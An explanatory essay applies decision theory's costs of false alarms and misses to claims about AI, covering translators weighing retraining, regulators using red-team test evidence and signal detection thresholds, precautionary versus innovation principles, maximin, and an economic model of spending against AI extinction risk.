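# When to act on claims about AI: how the costs of error set the threshold

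## Two ways of being wrong about a claim, and what each costs

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, distinguishes two errors about a claim. A false alarm is acting on a claim that proves false (in statistics, a false positive or type I error). A miss is failing to act on a claim that proves true (a false negative or type II error). The two rarely cost the same, and their relative costs determine how probable a claim must be before it makes sense to act on it. Several professions have arrived at much the same rule. *Predictability and economic value* traces the weather forecasters' version to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Pauker and Kassirer derived one for physicians in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), and Elkan set it out for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

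A claim about AI is a statement about what AI is, can do or will do. It may concern capability (a system can translate a contract as well as a professional), timing (it will do so by 2029), economic effect (translators' incomes will halve), harm (a new model would help someone break into a hospital's computers) or consciousness (a system can suffer). The rule covers all of these, but its inputs are far easier to state for income than for consciousness, where a false alarm means caring for something that feels nothing and a miss means leaving suffering unaddressed.

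A translator who hears that AI will take most translation work within three years may wonder whether to retrain. The claim combines capability, timing and economic effect, and whether it is true depends heavily on what "take most" means. 樊 (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, a Chinese newspaper article, reports figures from Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing: companies deliver nearly 30% of translation tasks by technology alone and about 40% by machine translation that a person then edits. If AI has taken the work when a person edits its draft, the claim already holds for those companies. If only unedited output counts, they are still well short of it. In *Interpreters and Translators*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts that employment will grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, from 73,900 jobs to 75,400. But the forecast covers jobs rather than tasks, so it could come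 true even if machines write most first drafts.

Neither number measures pay, which this decision depends on. The closest evidence is a European survey described in *Face à l'IA, 37 % des traducteurs littéraires interrogés envisageraient de changer* (Solym, 2026). About 30% of the 1,785 literary translators surveyed reported fewer commissions, lost prospects or a shift to worse-paid work, and blamed AI. They were volunteers, not a representative sample. The translator would therefore do better to restate the claim in terms of pay, for example that income from translating will fall to a third of its present level within three years.

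### The four outcomes

Suppose the translator earns $60,000 a year, close to the US median of $60,170, and is considering the next six years. Retraining means a year without income, $15,000 in fees, and then $55,000 a year in an occupation that AI does not affect. If the translator stays and the claim is false, they earn $60,000 every year. If the claim is true, they earn $40,000 a year for three years, while rates fall, and $20,000 a year after that.

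These numbers are illustrative, except for the median, but the slow decline resembles what translators describe. In Japan Today's *'My job is going'*, Jessica Spengler, who translates from German, says some publishers have offered her less than she was getting ten years ago. Cambrian News' *The human touch* describes Sarah Michele, a German and Indonesian translator who now corrects machine output for significantly less than she earned translating.

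| | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Translator retrains | $260,000 (right choice) | $260,000 (false alarm: $100,000 short) |
| Translator stays | $180,000 (miss: $80,000 short) | $360,000 (right choice) |

The cost of an error is how much worse off the translator is than if they had made the right choice in the same world, so it compares outcomes within one column. Differences between columns don't count. If the claim is true, even a translator who retrains in time ends up $100,000 poorer than one who stayed in a world where it was false, but no choice of theirs could have prevented that. The cost of missing a frightening claim can therefore be small if people could have done little about it.

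Costs of this kind can guide decisions, but their total doesn't give the actual profit or loss. Elkan's example is a bank that scores a refused good customer as 1 (the profit it gave up), an approved bad customer as 5 (the money it lent) and both right decisions as 0. A bank with one customer for each of these four outcomes ends up 4 poorer, and a bank with four customers who all borrow and repay ends up 4 richer, a difference of 8. The error scores total 6 and 0, a difference of only 6, though they still pick the right answer for each applicant.

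### The threshold

Write *a* for the cost of a false alarm, *b* for the cost of a miss and *p* for the probability of the claim. Acting is an error only in the world where the claim is false, so its expected cost (the cost in each world, weighted by that world's probability) is (1 − *p*)*a*. Not acting is an error only where the claim is true, and its expected cost is *pb*. Acting is the better choice when

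*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*

Multiplying out the right-hand side and collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*a* + *b*) > *a*, and hence

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. When the two errors are equally bad (*a*:*b* of 1:1), it is 50%, so the claim has to be more likely than not. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (1:9), the threshold drops to 10%, and when a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss (9:1), it rises to 90%. In terms of odds, the rule is to act when the odds on the claim are better than *a* to *b*.

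The translator's threshold is 100/(100 + 80), or about 56%, so someone who gives the claim a 30% chance should not leave work to retrain.

The same threshold is used in medicine, with *B* in place of *b* and *H* in place of *a*. In *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* the harm of treating a healthy one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a regulator for whom releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator should delay release when the probability that the model is unsafe exceeds 1/101, just under 1%.

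A regulator can delay a model at 2% while believing that it is probably safe. As Elkan points out, it can be right to act as if the less probable case were true, and a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. But the stakes should not change *p*, which should come from the quality of the evidence and the base rate (the probability before that evidence). Someone who raises their estimate because a miss would be terrible has counted the miss twice, since *b* already includes it. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) found that small language models made this mistake. Each model gave a probability and was then told the payoffs, with the evidence unchanged. The models shifted their probabilities, and they often made choices inconsistent with those probabilities too.

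### When the action is a precaution

Many decisions about AI are simpler. A measure costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss *L* if it is. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) illustrates this with Aesop's shepherd. If six villagers each give up an hour worth $10 to run up the hill, *C* is $60. If a wolf that reaches the flock takes three sheep worth $200 each, *L* is $600.

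With no wolf about, the villagers who run have wasted $60, so *a* = *C*. With a wolf about, running still costs $60 and staying put costs $600, so a miss leaves them $540 worse off and *b* = *L* − *C*. The two costs add up to *L*, and the threshold becomes

*C* / *L*

which here is 10%. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give users of weather forecasts the same advice: if the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, take it whenever the forecast probability is above a tenth.

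Using the whole loss *L* in place of *b* is an easy mistake, and it ignores the cost of the precaution when the precaution is needed. For the villagers, this makes little difference to the threshold (9.1% instead of 10%), but for a precaution that costs half the loss, it gives a threshold of 33% instead of 50%.

But few precautions prevent the whole loss. If the measure prevents only a fraction *e* of it, the threshold is *C*/(*eL*). Djulbegovic and colleagues reach the same form for treatments that prevent only part of an illness's harm. Villagers who can save only half the sheep should act only if the chance of a wolf is at least 20%. If *eL* is smaller than *C*, they should stay at home even if they can see the wolf.

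A low threshold produces many false alarms, even when it is the right threshold. Roulston and Smith note that a shepherd who shouts when he thinks there is a 10% chance of a wolf might be wrong as often as nine times in ten, even if his probabilities are perfectly reliable. The villagers in the fable lost patience after two or three false alarms. A run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the threshold was too low.

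### Costs belong to an action and a person

The derivation gives a threshold for each action a translator might take on the claim that AI will take most translation work, not for the claim itself. The threshold for leaving a job is much higher than the one for taking an evening course. Suppose the course costs $6,000, the translator keeps working while taking it, and it leads to the same $55,000 occupation after three years if translation collapses. If the claim is false, the translator loses $6,000. If it is true, they end up with $279,000 over the six years, compared with $180,000 if they had stayed without taking the course, so not taking it costs them $99,000. The threshold for the course is therefore 6/(6 + 99), or about 6%. A 30% probability that the claim is true justifies taking the course but not resigning.

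The course also weakens the case for resigning, because it is a better alternative than simply staying. Resigning brings in less than taking the course whether the claim is false ($260,000 against $354,000) or true ($260,000 against $279,000). In Elkan's term, the course dominates resigning, so resigning is the worse choice however probable the claim is. This assumes that the new occupation will still have openings in three years. If it doesn't, resigning early could be the better choice again.

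The costs of error differ between people as much as between actions. A translator with two working years left would earn $40,000 by retraining full-time. Staying would bring in $80,000 if the claim is true and $120,000 if it is false, so retraining loses money either way. Holly Parsons, a 24-year-old translator who spoke to AFP for the article in Japan Today, earns most of her income as a children's activity leader and would give up little by leaving translation. Sarah Michele had her last translation job three months before Cambrian News spoke to her, so she has already lost most of the income that retraining would put at risk. The AFP article also describes a London director of photography who is retraining as an outdoor instructor at minimum wage. If film work recovers, acting on a false alarm will have cost him a lot of income.

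Some of the difference is not financial. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. In their formula, doubling that weight doubles the threshold. Similarly, two translators with the same figures in the table could both be right to choose differently if one loves the work and the other is tired of it.

### Symmetry and size

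Two errors are symmetric when they cost the same, whatever the amount. Someone deciding whether to switch subscriptions after hearing that a new AI model writes better letters might lose $20 by switching wrongly and $20 by staying wrongly. A family deciding whether to sell its house after hearing claims about AI and local jobs might lose $400,000 either way. The threshold for acting is 50% in both cases. More generally, Elkan states that multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision.

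What changes is the price of getting the decision wrong. *StateComp* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should summarise their own history, has a compact formula for it. Choosing on the wrong side of the threshold adds an expected cost of

(*a* + *b*) × |*p* − threshold|

At a probability of 60%, ignoring the claim costs the letter-writer $4 on average and the family $80,000. The translator, at 30%, would lose an expected $46,000 by resigning instead of staying, and $25,500 by staying without the evening course. So the ratio of the two costs determines which way to choose, and their sum determines how much effort the choice is worth, including finding out more before deciding. If a loss is large enough to leave someone unable to continue, it may be wrong to average it against gains at all.

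### Judging the costs

Five questions get most of the way to *a* and *b*.

1. What is the action? It should be something a person could do on a given day, such as enrolling in the course that starts in January. "Taking AI seriously" has no cost that anyone could estimate.
2. What is the alternative? This means whatever the person would otherwise really do, which is seldom nothing. The evening course shows how much can hang on it.
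3. Who pays? A company that delays a model bears the cost of the delay, while strangers may bear much of the harm from an unsafe release. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* makes the parallel point about medicine, where the costs to society include lost work that a hospital's own accounts leave out, and where doctors and patients value the same outcomes differently.
4. What can the decision-maker recover? Fees are gone, but a skill remains, and former clients may or may not come back. Only the part that stays lost belongs in the cost.
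5. By when? Some actions stop working after a date. If next year's course would serve nearly as well, missing this year's costs a year's delay and not a career.

The answers have to be about the same event as the probability they are used with. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against double counting, where the same bad outcome helps define both the probability and the loss. If *p* is the chance that AI does most translation, then *b* should be the average loss across translators who would keep their clients in that case and those who would not. If *p* is the chance that this translator's own income collapses, *b* is the full loss from the collapse.

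When the harm from an error can't be measured in money, *Three myths* suggests asking how many false alarms one would accept to catch one true case. A surgeon who thinks finding one ovarian cancer is worth 16 unnecessary operations has a threshold of 1/(1 + 16), or 6%, and a more risk-averse person might go as low as 1%. A rough range is often enough. A translator who would take between five and twenty unnecessary evening courses to avoid being left without a trade once has a threshold between about 5% and 17%. A probability of 30% is above that whole range, so the translator doesn't need to narrow it.

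The method needs both costs to set a threshold. In one example from Yamin and colleagues, a student may drop out. Needless support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 9.1%. Without the cost of needless support, the threshold can't be calculated. A headline that gives the chance of mass unemployment or of an AI catastrophe leaves out even more, because it gives a value for *p* but none for *a* or *b*.

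## The view that expected cost alone should set the threshold

If the costs of the two errors set the threshold, there is no reason to prefer caution or boldness in general. A government could be right to block an AI product with a 5% chance of causing a regional blackout and to allow another with a 60% chance of producing badly written adverts. Much of the debate about AI policy instead starts from a general preference for caution or boldness. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft section of a study on AI governance, argues that the law has to begin closer to either the precautionary principle, under which innovators need permission first, or the proactionary principle, under which they don't.

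Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that moderate versions of precaution and its opposite are two extreme results of a single calculation from signal detection theory. The inputs are the costs of error, the base rate and the quality of the evidence. The rule in the previous section took the probability *p* as given. Signal detection theory starts a step earlier, with ambiguous evidence, and gives a threshold for how strong that evidence must be before someone should act on it.

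### Where to put the cutoff

Psychologists use the theory to study how people judge faint or ambiguous signals. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a scowl. Angry people scowl more on average than people who are only concentrating, but any particular scowl could come from either state.

Evidence about an AI product can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a regulator gives every new product a test on which higher scores suggest harm. The scores of harmless products form a bell curve around 0, and those of harmful products form a bell curve of the same width around a higher value, *d′*. Measured in standard deviations of either curve, *d′* is the test's discriminability. At a discriminability of 1, a random harmful product outscores a random harmless one 76% of the time. At 3, it does so 98% of the time. At 0,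 the curves coincide and the score is no better than a coin toss.

The regulator chooses a cutoff and blocks every product that scores above it. A harmless product above the cutoff is a false alarm, and a harmful product below it is a miss. A lower cutoff means fewer misses and more false alarms, and as long as the curves overlap, no cutoff avoids both.

To find the best one, consider a product that scores exactly at the cutoff. Blocking it and allowing it should have the same expected cost, because otherwise the regulator could do better by moving the cutoff slightly. By the rule in the previous section, the two costs are equal when the odds that the product is harmful are *a* to *b*, where *a* is the cost of a false alarm and *b* the cost of a miss. Bayes' rule gives those odds as the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a harmful product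 is to get this score than a harmless one. Rearranging gives

likelihood ratio at the cutoff = odds against the claim × (*a* / *b*)

Kaivanto calls the right-hand side the expected-cost ratio, written *R* here. It differs from the cost ratio *a*/*b* because it includes the base rate.

Suppose 10% of products are harmful, so the odds against harm are 9 to 1, and a miss costs 90 times as much as a false alarm. Then *R* is 9 × 1/90, or 0.1. The regulator should block a product even if its score is almost ten times as likely to come from a harmless product as from a harmful one. If half of all products are harmful and a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, *R* is again 0.1, so the cutoff is the same.

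For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a score *x* is exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2). Setting this equal to *R* and solving for *x* gives Kaivanto's formula for the best cutoff:

*x* = *d′*/2 + ln(*R*)/*d′*

where ln is the natural logarithm. When *R* is 1, the logarithm is zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the curves. A smaller *R* moves it down, so the regulator blocks more, and a larger *R* moves it up.

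The base rate and the costs enter the formula in the same way. If the odds of harm fall tenfold and the cost of missing it rises tenfold, the cutoff does not change. Kaivanto therefore rejects the common rule that one may ignore any risk below some fixed probability. A small enough base rate will outweigh any given costs, but how small depends on those costs and on the quality of the evidence.

For the same reason, there is no single correct cutoff for a test. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) showed that physicians can choose different cutoffs for the same diagnostic test, depending on whether they care about health costs, financial costs or how much information the test gives. The best cutoff can also change over time. *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets* (2026) argues that when software screens transactions for money laundering, the best threshold for flagging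 a transaction changes with the amount of crime and the relative costs of error, even if the software stays the same.

### What better evidence changes

The table applies the formula to an expected-cost ratio of 0.1. The last column assumes that half of all products are harmful, blocking a harmless product costs 1, and allowing a harmful one costs 10.

| Discriminability | Best cutoff | Harmless products blocked | Harmful products caught | Expected cost per product |
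|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (block everything) | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.80 | 96% | 99.7% | 0.49 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 56% | 98.4% | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 23% | 98.8% | 0.17 |

With a discriminability of 1, the best the regulator can do is block 96% of harmless products to catch 99.7% of harmful ones. The blocking rate is this high because the evidence is weak and a miss is costly. The test lowers the expected cost by only 1% compared with blocking everything. With a discriminability of 3 and the same costs, the regulator blocks 23% of harmless products and still catches 98.8% of harmful ones. The better evidence removes three quarters of the false alarms and about two thirds of the expected cost.

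The regulator catches a slightly smaller share of harmful products in the last row than in the second. With better evidence, a product with a low score is less likely to be harmful, so the regulator can raise the cutoff and accept a few more misses in return for far fewer false alarms.

In *Better Decisions through Science*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan distinguish two ways to improve yes-or-no diagnoses, by making them more accurate and by striking a better balance between catching true cases and raising false alarms. Arguments about whether a regulator is too cautious are usually about that balance. But if the regulator's evidence is poor, moving the cutoff can only trade one kind of error for the other, and a better test would do more good.

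*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how poor the evidence can be from safety tests in which people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. The regulator from the previous section should delay a model when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds 1/101. Suppose that probability is 2% before testing. Testers then try 520 prompts, the number in the AdvBench benchmark, and none produces harmful output.

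How much that should reassure the regulator depends on how often an unsafe model would have failed. If unsafe models produce harm on 1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.5%, an acceptable model is about 14 times as likely to pass all 520. The probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.15%, and the regulator should release it. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, an acceptable model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass. The probability falls to about 1.5%, still above the threshold, so the regulator should keep delaying. Bringing it below the threshold of 1/101 would take about 1,430 prompts with no harmful output, assuming the prompts are independent trials.

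A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from acceptable ones needs far fewer attempts. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attack then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, which lowers the regulator's estimate of that probability from 2% to 0.2%. An attack that succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence. The regulator therefore needs to know how often an attack succeeds against each kind of model, and laboratories that report only how often attacks succeed leave out that comparison.

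Scientific convention is a poor substitute for this calculation. Many disciplines accept a result as significant only if a false alarm would occur at most 5% of the time, whatever the errors cost. At a discriminability of 1, a regulator who followed that convention would catch only 26% of harmful products. That cutoff would be the best one only if *R* were about 3.1, so the convention in effect gives more weight to avoiding false alarms than to avoiding misses. Kaivanto describes the precautionary principle as a patch for this mismatch between scientific practice and the needs of policy. He argues that the principle would be unnecessary if scientists reported probabilities and policymakers applied their own costs to them.

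### When the base rate is wrong

The base rate is often the least certain input, especially for a disaster that has never happened. A building's sprinkler system is a simple model of the problem. Running the sprinklers costs $1,000 in water damage, and an unchecked fire costs $400,000, or 400 times as much. There is a fire during 1% of the sensor's checks. Smoke readings follow one bell curve when there is a fire and another when there isn't, and the two means are two standard deviations apart (a discriminability of 2).

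Since *a* is $1,000 and *b* is $399,000, *R* is 99/399, or about 0.25. With the best cutoff, the sprinklers run on 38% of the occasions without a fire and fail to run in 4.5% of fires. These errors cost an average of $556 per occasion.

If the owner underestimates the odds of fire by a factor of 20 and sets the cutoff accordingly, the sprinklers rarely run without a fire, but they fail to run in 42% of fires, and the average cost rises by $1,160. If the owner overestimates the odds by the same factor, the sprinklers run on 88% of the occasions without a fire, but the average cost rises by only $322, less than a third as much.

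The result reverses if the fire is rarer or less destructive, so it doesn't show that people should always err on the side of overestimating rare disasters.

| Cost of a fire | Actual base rate | Added cost of underestimating the odds 20-fold | Added cost of overestimating them 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 1% | $1,160 | $322 |
| $400,000 | 0.1% | $143 | $334 |
| $50,000 | 1% | $181 | $346 |

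Whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate the danger depends on whether the base rate is above or below the threshold *C*/*L* from the previous section, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. In the top row, the threshold is 0.25% and the base rate is 1%, so an owner with a broken sensor should run the sprinklers. Overestimating the danger is the better mistake there because it pushes the owner further towards what would be right without any evidence. In the other two rows, the base rate is below the threshold, so underestimating is better for the same reason. For bell curves of equal width, this rule holds exactly for any discriminability and any size of mistake, provided the over- and underestimates are by the same factor.

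Underestimating therefore looks worse across most combinations of costs and base rates if they include disasters that cost thousands of times as much as the precaution. If a disaster would cost 100,000 times as much, the threshold is one in 100,000, and almost any base rate that people would bother to discuss is above it. A different selection of cases would make overestimating look like the usual danger.

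The difference depends on how good the evidence is. With a discriminability of 0.5 in the original example, underestimating the odds adds $2,995 and overestimating them adds less than $1, because the sensor is so poor that the owner should run the sprinklers almost every time anyway. With a discriminability of 4, the figures are $141 and $99, so a good sensor prevents most of the loss from a wrong base rate.

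Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% may be on either side of this line, depending on what the proposed measure costs. Underestimating the chance is the worse mistake if the measure would prevent the catastrophe for 1/400 of the loss, but overestimating it is worse if the measure costs a tenth of the loss. The stakes are still no reason to adjust the probability itself. If they give equal weight to 0.1% and 5%, they should use the average, 2.55%, which is more than 25 times the lower figure.

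### Precaution and innovation as two ends of one model

Kaivanto applies this method to the dispute over AI regulation. He distinguishes weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles, which weigh costs, from strong versions, which don't. The weak precautionary principle allows cost-effective measures against serious harm before the science is certain. An industry group in the European Union has promoted the innovation principle since 2013, asking EU institutions to assess the effect on innovation whenever they consider new rules. Kaivanto interprets the weak innovation principle as requiring regulators to count the full cost of false alarms, including the benefits people lose when a useful product never reaches them.

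A regulator who counts both kinds of error in full will sometimes get an extreme cutoff. When *R* is very small, the best cutoff is so low that practically any score would lead to a block. The regulator may as well block the product now, as the weak precautionary principle recommends. When *R* is very large, practically any score would lead to approval, as the weak innovation principle recommends. Kaivanto calls these cases red and green lights. In between, the evidence could change the decision, and he recommends an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring.

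The amber range widens as discriminability rises. In his illustrations, Kaivanto treats the light as red when the best cutoff would let through no more than about 0.4% of harmless products. Amber then runs from an *R* of about 0.23 to 4.3 when discriminability is 0.5, from about 0.04 to 23 when it is 1, and from about 1/260,000 to 260,000 when it is 3. With a discriminability of 3, only an enormous imbalance of expected costs justifies deciding without looking at the evidence.

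The colours divide a gradual change, so their boundaries depend on a tolerance that the regulator chooses. The earlier case, with an *R* of 0.1 and a discriminability of 1, counts as amber even though the best rule blocks 96% of harmless products. If the regulator treated letting through fewer than 5% of harmless products as close enough to letting through none, the boundary of the red range would move up to about 0.12 and the same case would become red.

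The amber recommendation also goes further than the formula, which gives a decision to block or allow for any score but assigns no cost to waiting for another score. Waiting is worthwhile only if the evidence is likely to improve soon enough to outweigh the harm or lost benefit in the meantime. Kaivanto shows how to include this by adding a second date to the model. Allowing a harmful product too early then destroys the option of deciding later with better evidence, so the value of that option becomes part of the cost of a miss. Limited trials, such as regulatory sandboxes, can also keep *R* in the middle range by restricting how much harm or benefit a product can cause.

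Precautions may themselves cause harm, which the model includes. Kaivanto's example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. Some of the replacements proved toxic in animal tests, and many cost more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The replacements also contributed to global warming. The ban causes these harms whether or not the original fear was correct. They make a false alarm worse and reduce the benefit of acting correctly, so they raise *R* and weaken the case for a red light.

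When discriminability is zero, there is no amber range. Every score has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the regulator should block if *R* is below 1 and allow if it is above 1. The decision then depends only on the base rate and the costs, and even a tiny imbalance between them is enough to decide it. This is the closest the model comes to a default, but it applies to one product and one measure, and it can be either to block or to allow.

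Kaivanto uses this case to explain polarisation. People who don't trust the science behave as though discriminability were zero. A group whose *R* is 0.9 will then want a ban, and a group whose *R* is 1.1 will want no restrictions, although they barely disagree about the expected costs. Kaivanto deduces this from the model, not from surveys. In the model, the effect doesn't require a complete loss of trust. Suppose two groups both think that half of all products are harmful, but one thinks a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm and the other thinks the errors cost the same. If they both trust a test with a discriminability of 3, they disagree on 11% of products. If the discriminability is 1, they disagree on 48%.

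### When nobody can agree on the costs

The most common objection to this approach is that the costs are guesses. A formula that relies on a guess can give a precise but untrustworthy answer, and whoever supplies the guess can choose the answer. Medicine has the same difficulty despite having much more data. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that decision-makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to say how they weigh benefits against harms, and sometimes don't know.

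Kaivanto thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose AI models, which companies adapt to thousands of uses. A regulator can list the likely uses of an AI system that reads medical scans and estimate the harm from blocking a good system or approving a bad one, but it can't do this for a general-purpose model. Some users will misuse the model by accident, others will use it to commit crimes, and criminals may take over the accounts of careless users. People can combine it with other tools in ways that neither the developer nor the regulator foresaw. Copies that run on private computers can easily cross borders. Kaivanto concludes that nobody can credibly identify the full set of measures and costs, and that his model therefore can't justify putting general-purpose models through a regulatory sandbox. He still applies it to specific products that companies build on them.

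This is a strong reason not to trust a single number for the cost of releasing a model, but a weaker reason to abandon the calculation, because a regulator who refuses to estimate the costs must still block the model or allow it. Allowing it at a 2% probability of serious harm makes sense only if a needless delay would cost at least 1/49 as much as the harm. Even if the regulator doesn't state this comparison, other people can work it out from the decision and ask whether it is reasonable.

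The regulator, like the translator, does not always need a precise figure. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, deals with uncertain costs by setting out seven cost ratios in advance. As one error goes from a tenth as costly as the other to nine times as costly, the threshold for keeping a kidney in the standard sequence of offers falls from 91% to 10%. The main results use a ratio that gives a threshold of 67%, but a reader who disagrees with that ratio can look at another. In the AI example, one official might think a miss costs 60 times as much as a needless delay, and another 10,000 times. They can still agree to delay the model at a probability of 2%, because delay then has the lower expected cost whenever the ratio is above 49.

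The method gives no answer when plausible costs fall on both sides of the line. This may well happen with a general-purpose model, which might both speed up medical research and help someone build a weapon. Even then, more evidence about the model would reduce the damage from being wrong about the costs. Suppose the correct *R* in the earlier table is 0.1 and the regulator mistakenly uses 1. The mistake raises the expected cost per product by 1.20 when discriminability is 1, but by only 0.19 when it is 3.

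Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups will contest the costs, the quality of the evidence and the regulator's tolerance for surprises. He offers the model mainly as a structure for regulators' reasoning, not as a formula to follow mechanically. Using it does at least require each side to state which costs it is counting.

Some people go further and refuse to trade off certain values at all. Psychologists call these protected values. In Kaivanto's example, someone who regards life in an ecosystem as sacred would not accept the extinction of a single species for any economic gain. Others may feel the same way about human survival. Some supporters of innovation hold equivalent values. Kaivanto cites the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which argued in a 2019 report that speculative concerns about AI shouldn't hold back its concrete benefits.

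In the formula, a protected value behaves like an infinite cost. If a miss is infinitely bad, *R* is zero and the regulator must block every product that has any chance of causing that harm. No test can change this, because no test reduces the probability to zero. If the other side also treats a false alarm as infinitely bad, *R* is infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined.

Kaivanto responds by requiring all costs in the model to be finite, however large, because infinite costs violate standard decision theory's assumption of continuity. Under this assumption, if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. He accepts that allowing infinite costs would produce clear recommendations within each like-minded group. But the groups' recommendations would contradict each other,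 and the precautionary and innovation principles would no longer be compatible.

That is a good argument for keeping costs finite when people with different values have to share one policy. It doesn't show that people with protected values are mistaken, since they would reject the continuity assumption in the disputed cases. Finite costs can still be very large, so a regulator can give human survival enormous weight without letting every remote possibility of catastrophe decide its policy.

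## The view that a small chance of irreversible harm is enough

Some people who accept that the costs of error should set the threshold argue that even a small chance of AI killing everyone, or permanently taking control away from humanity, is reason enough to act. A government that bans a useful product can lift the ban later, but nobody would be left to learn from a mistake that caused extinction. The loss would also fall on people who had no say in building AI, and no unaffected country could send help. Most of the proposed measures would do little harm by comparison.

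All of this lowers the threshold *C*/(*eL*), the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent, without making a catastrophe more probable. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) writes that GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000 and that US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. The newsletter Platypus Economics explains where a value like that comes from. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average.

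Suppose a safety programme costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or $8,500 per person in total. If it removed all the risk that AI kills everyone, it would be worth the money at any risk above 0.085%. If it removed a tenth of the risk, the threshold would be 0.85%, and if it removed a hundredth, 8.5%. Two people who both put the risk at 1% could therefore disagree about the programme because one expects it to work better.

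### The weak and strong precautionary principles

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the UN's Earth Summit in 1992, is a weak version of the precautionary principle. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. The version is weak because it rules out one excuse for waiting but still lets governments reject a measure that costs too much.

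Scientists, lawyers and activists drew up the stronger Wingspread Statement at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

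A regulator who applied the Rio version to AI could not decline to require a cheap security test merely because nobody had proved that a model was dangerous, but could still reject a ten-year ban on new models. Under the Wingspread version, a developer would have to show that its model was safe. No test can prove that completely, so how strict the rule was would depend on how much proof the regulator demanded. A regulator who demanded complete proof would in effect use a threshold of zero.

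### Choosing by the worst case

Maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, also has a threshold of zero. The villagers in the wolf example lose at most $60 if they run up the hill and at most $600 if they stay at home, so under maximin they should run. Even if the chance of a wolf is one in a million, the rule has them act as though it were certain to come.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Maximin* (2020) that the maximin rule is generally a bad one for regulators but can make sense under certain conditions. When ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favours eliminating the worst case, either because it is fairly probable or because it is so bad that even a low probability outweighs the cost, maximin is only a shortcut. It matters more when extreme outcomes are unusually likely compared with moderately bad ones, or when nobody can assign probabilities,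 which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Even then, Sunstein is wary of using it if removing the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up very large gains.

AI only partly meets these conditions. People assign probabilities to an AI catastrophe, although the estimates vary widely, and the gains from AI could be enormous. Sunstein's reservation therefore applies much more to a permanent halt than to a requirement that companies let in outside inspectors.

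Maximin can also fail to recommend anything. If one country would carry on building advanced AI after another stopped, extinction is the worst outcome for the second country whether it stops or continues. Maximin then ranks the two choices equally, even if stopping would make extinction much less likely. Anyone who prefers stopping for that reason is relying on probabilities, which maximin ignores.

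### How much to spend

Jones asks how much a country should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI, assuming that development goes ahead. Covid-19 persuaded him that standard economics could address the question, which he had first thought too open-ended. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that 4% was not clearly the right amount, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

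In his model, people spend ten years dividing their income between consumption and safety. At the end there is a single chance of extinction, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending lowers the risk, with diminishing returns:

risk = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀ × exp(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *φ* is the share of that risk that money can remove, *x* is the spending and *α* is how quickly spending reduces the risk. People should keep spending until another dollar spent on safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

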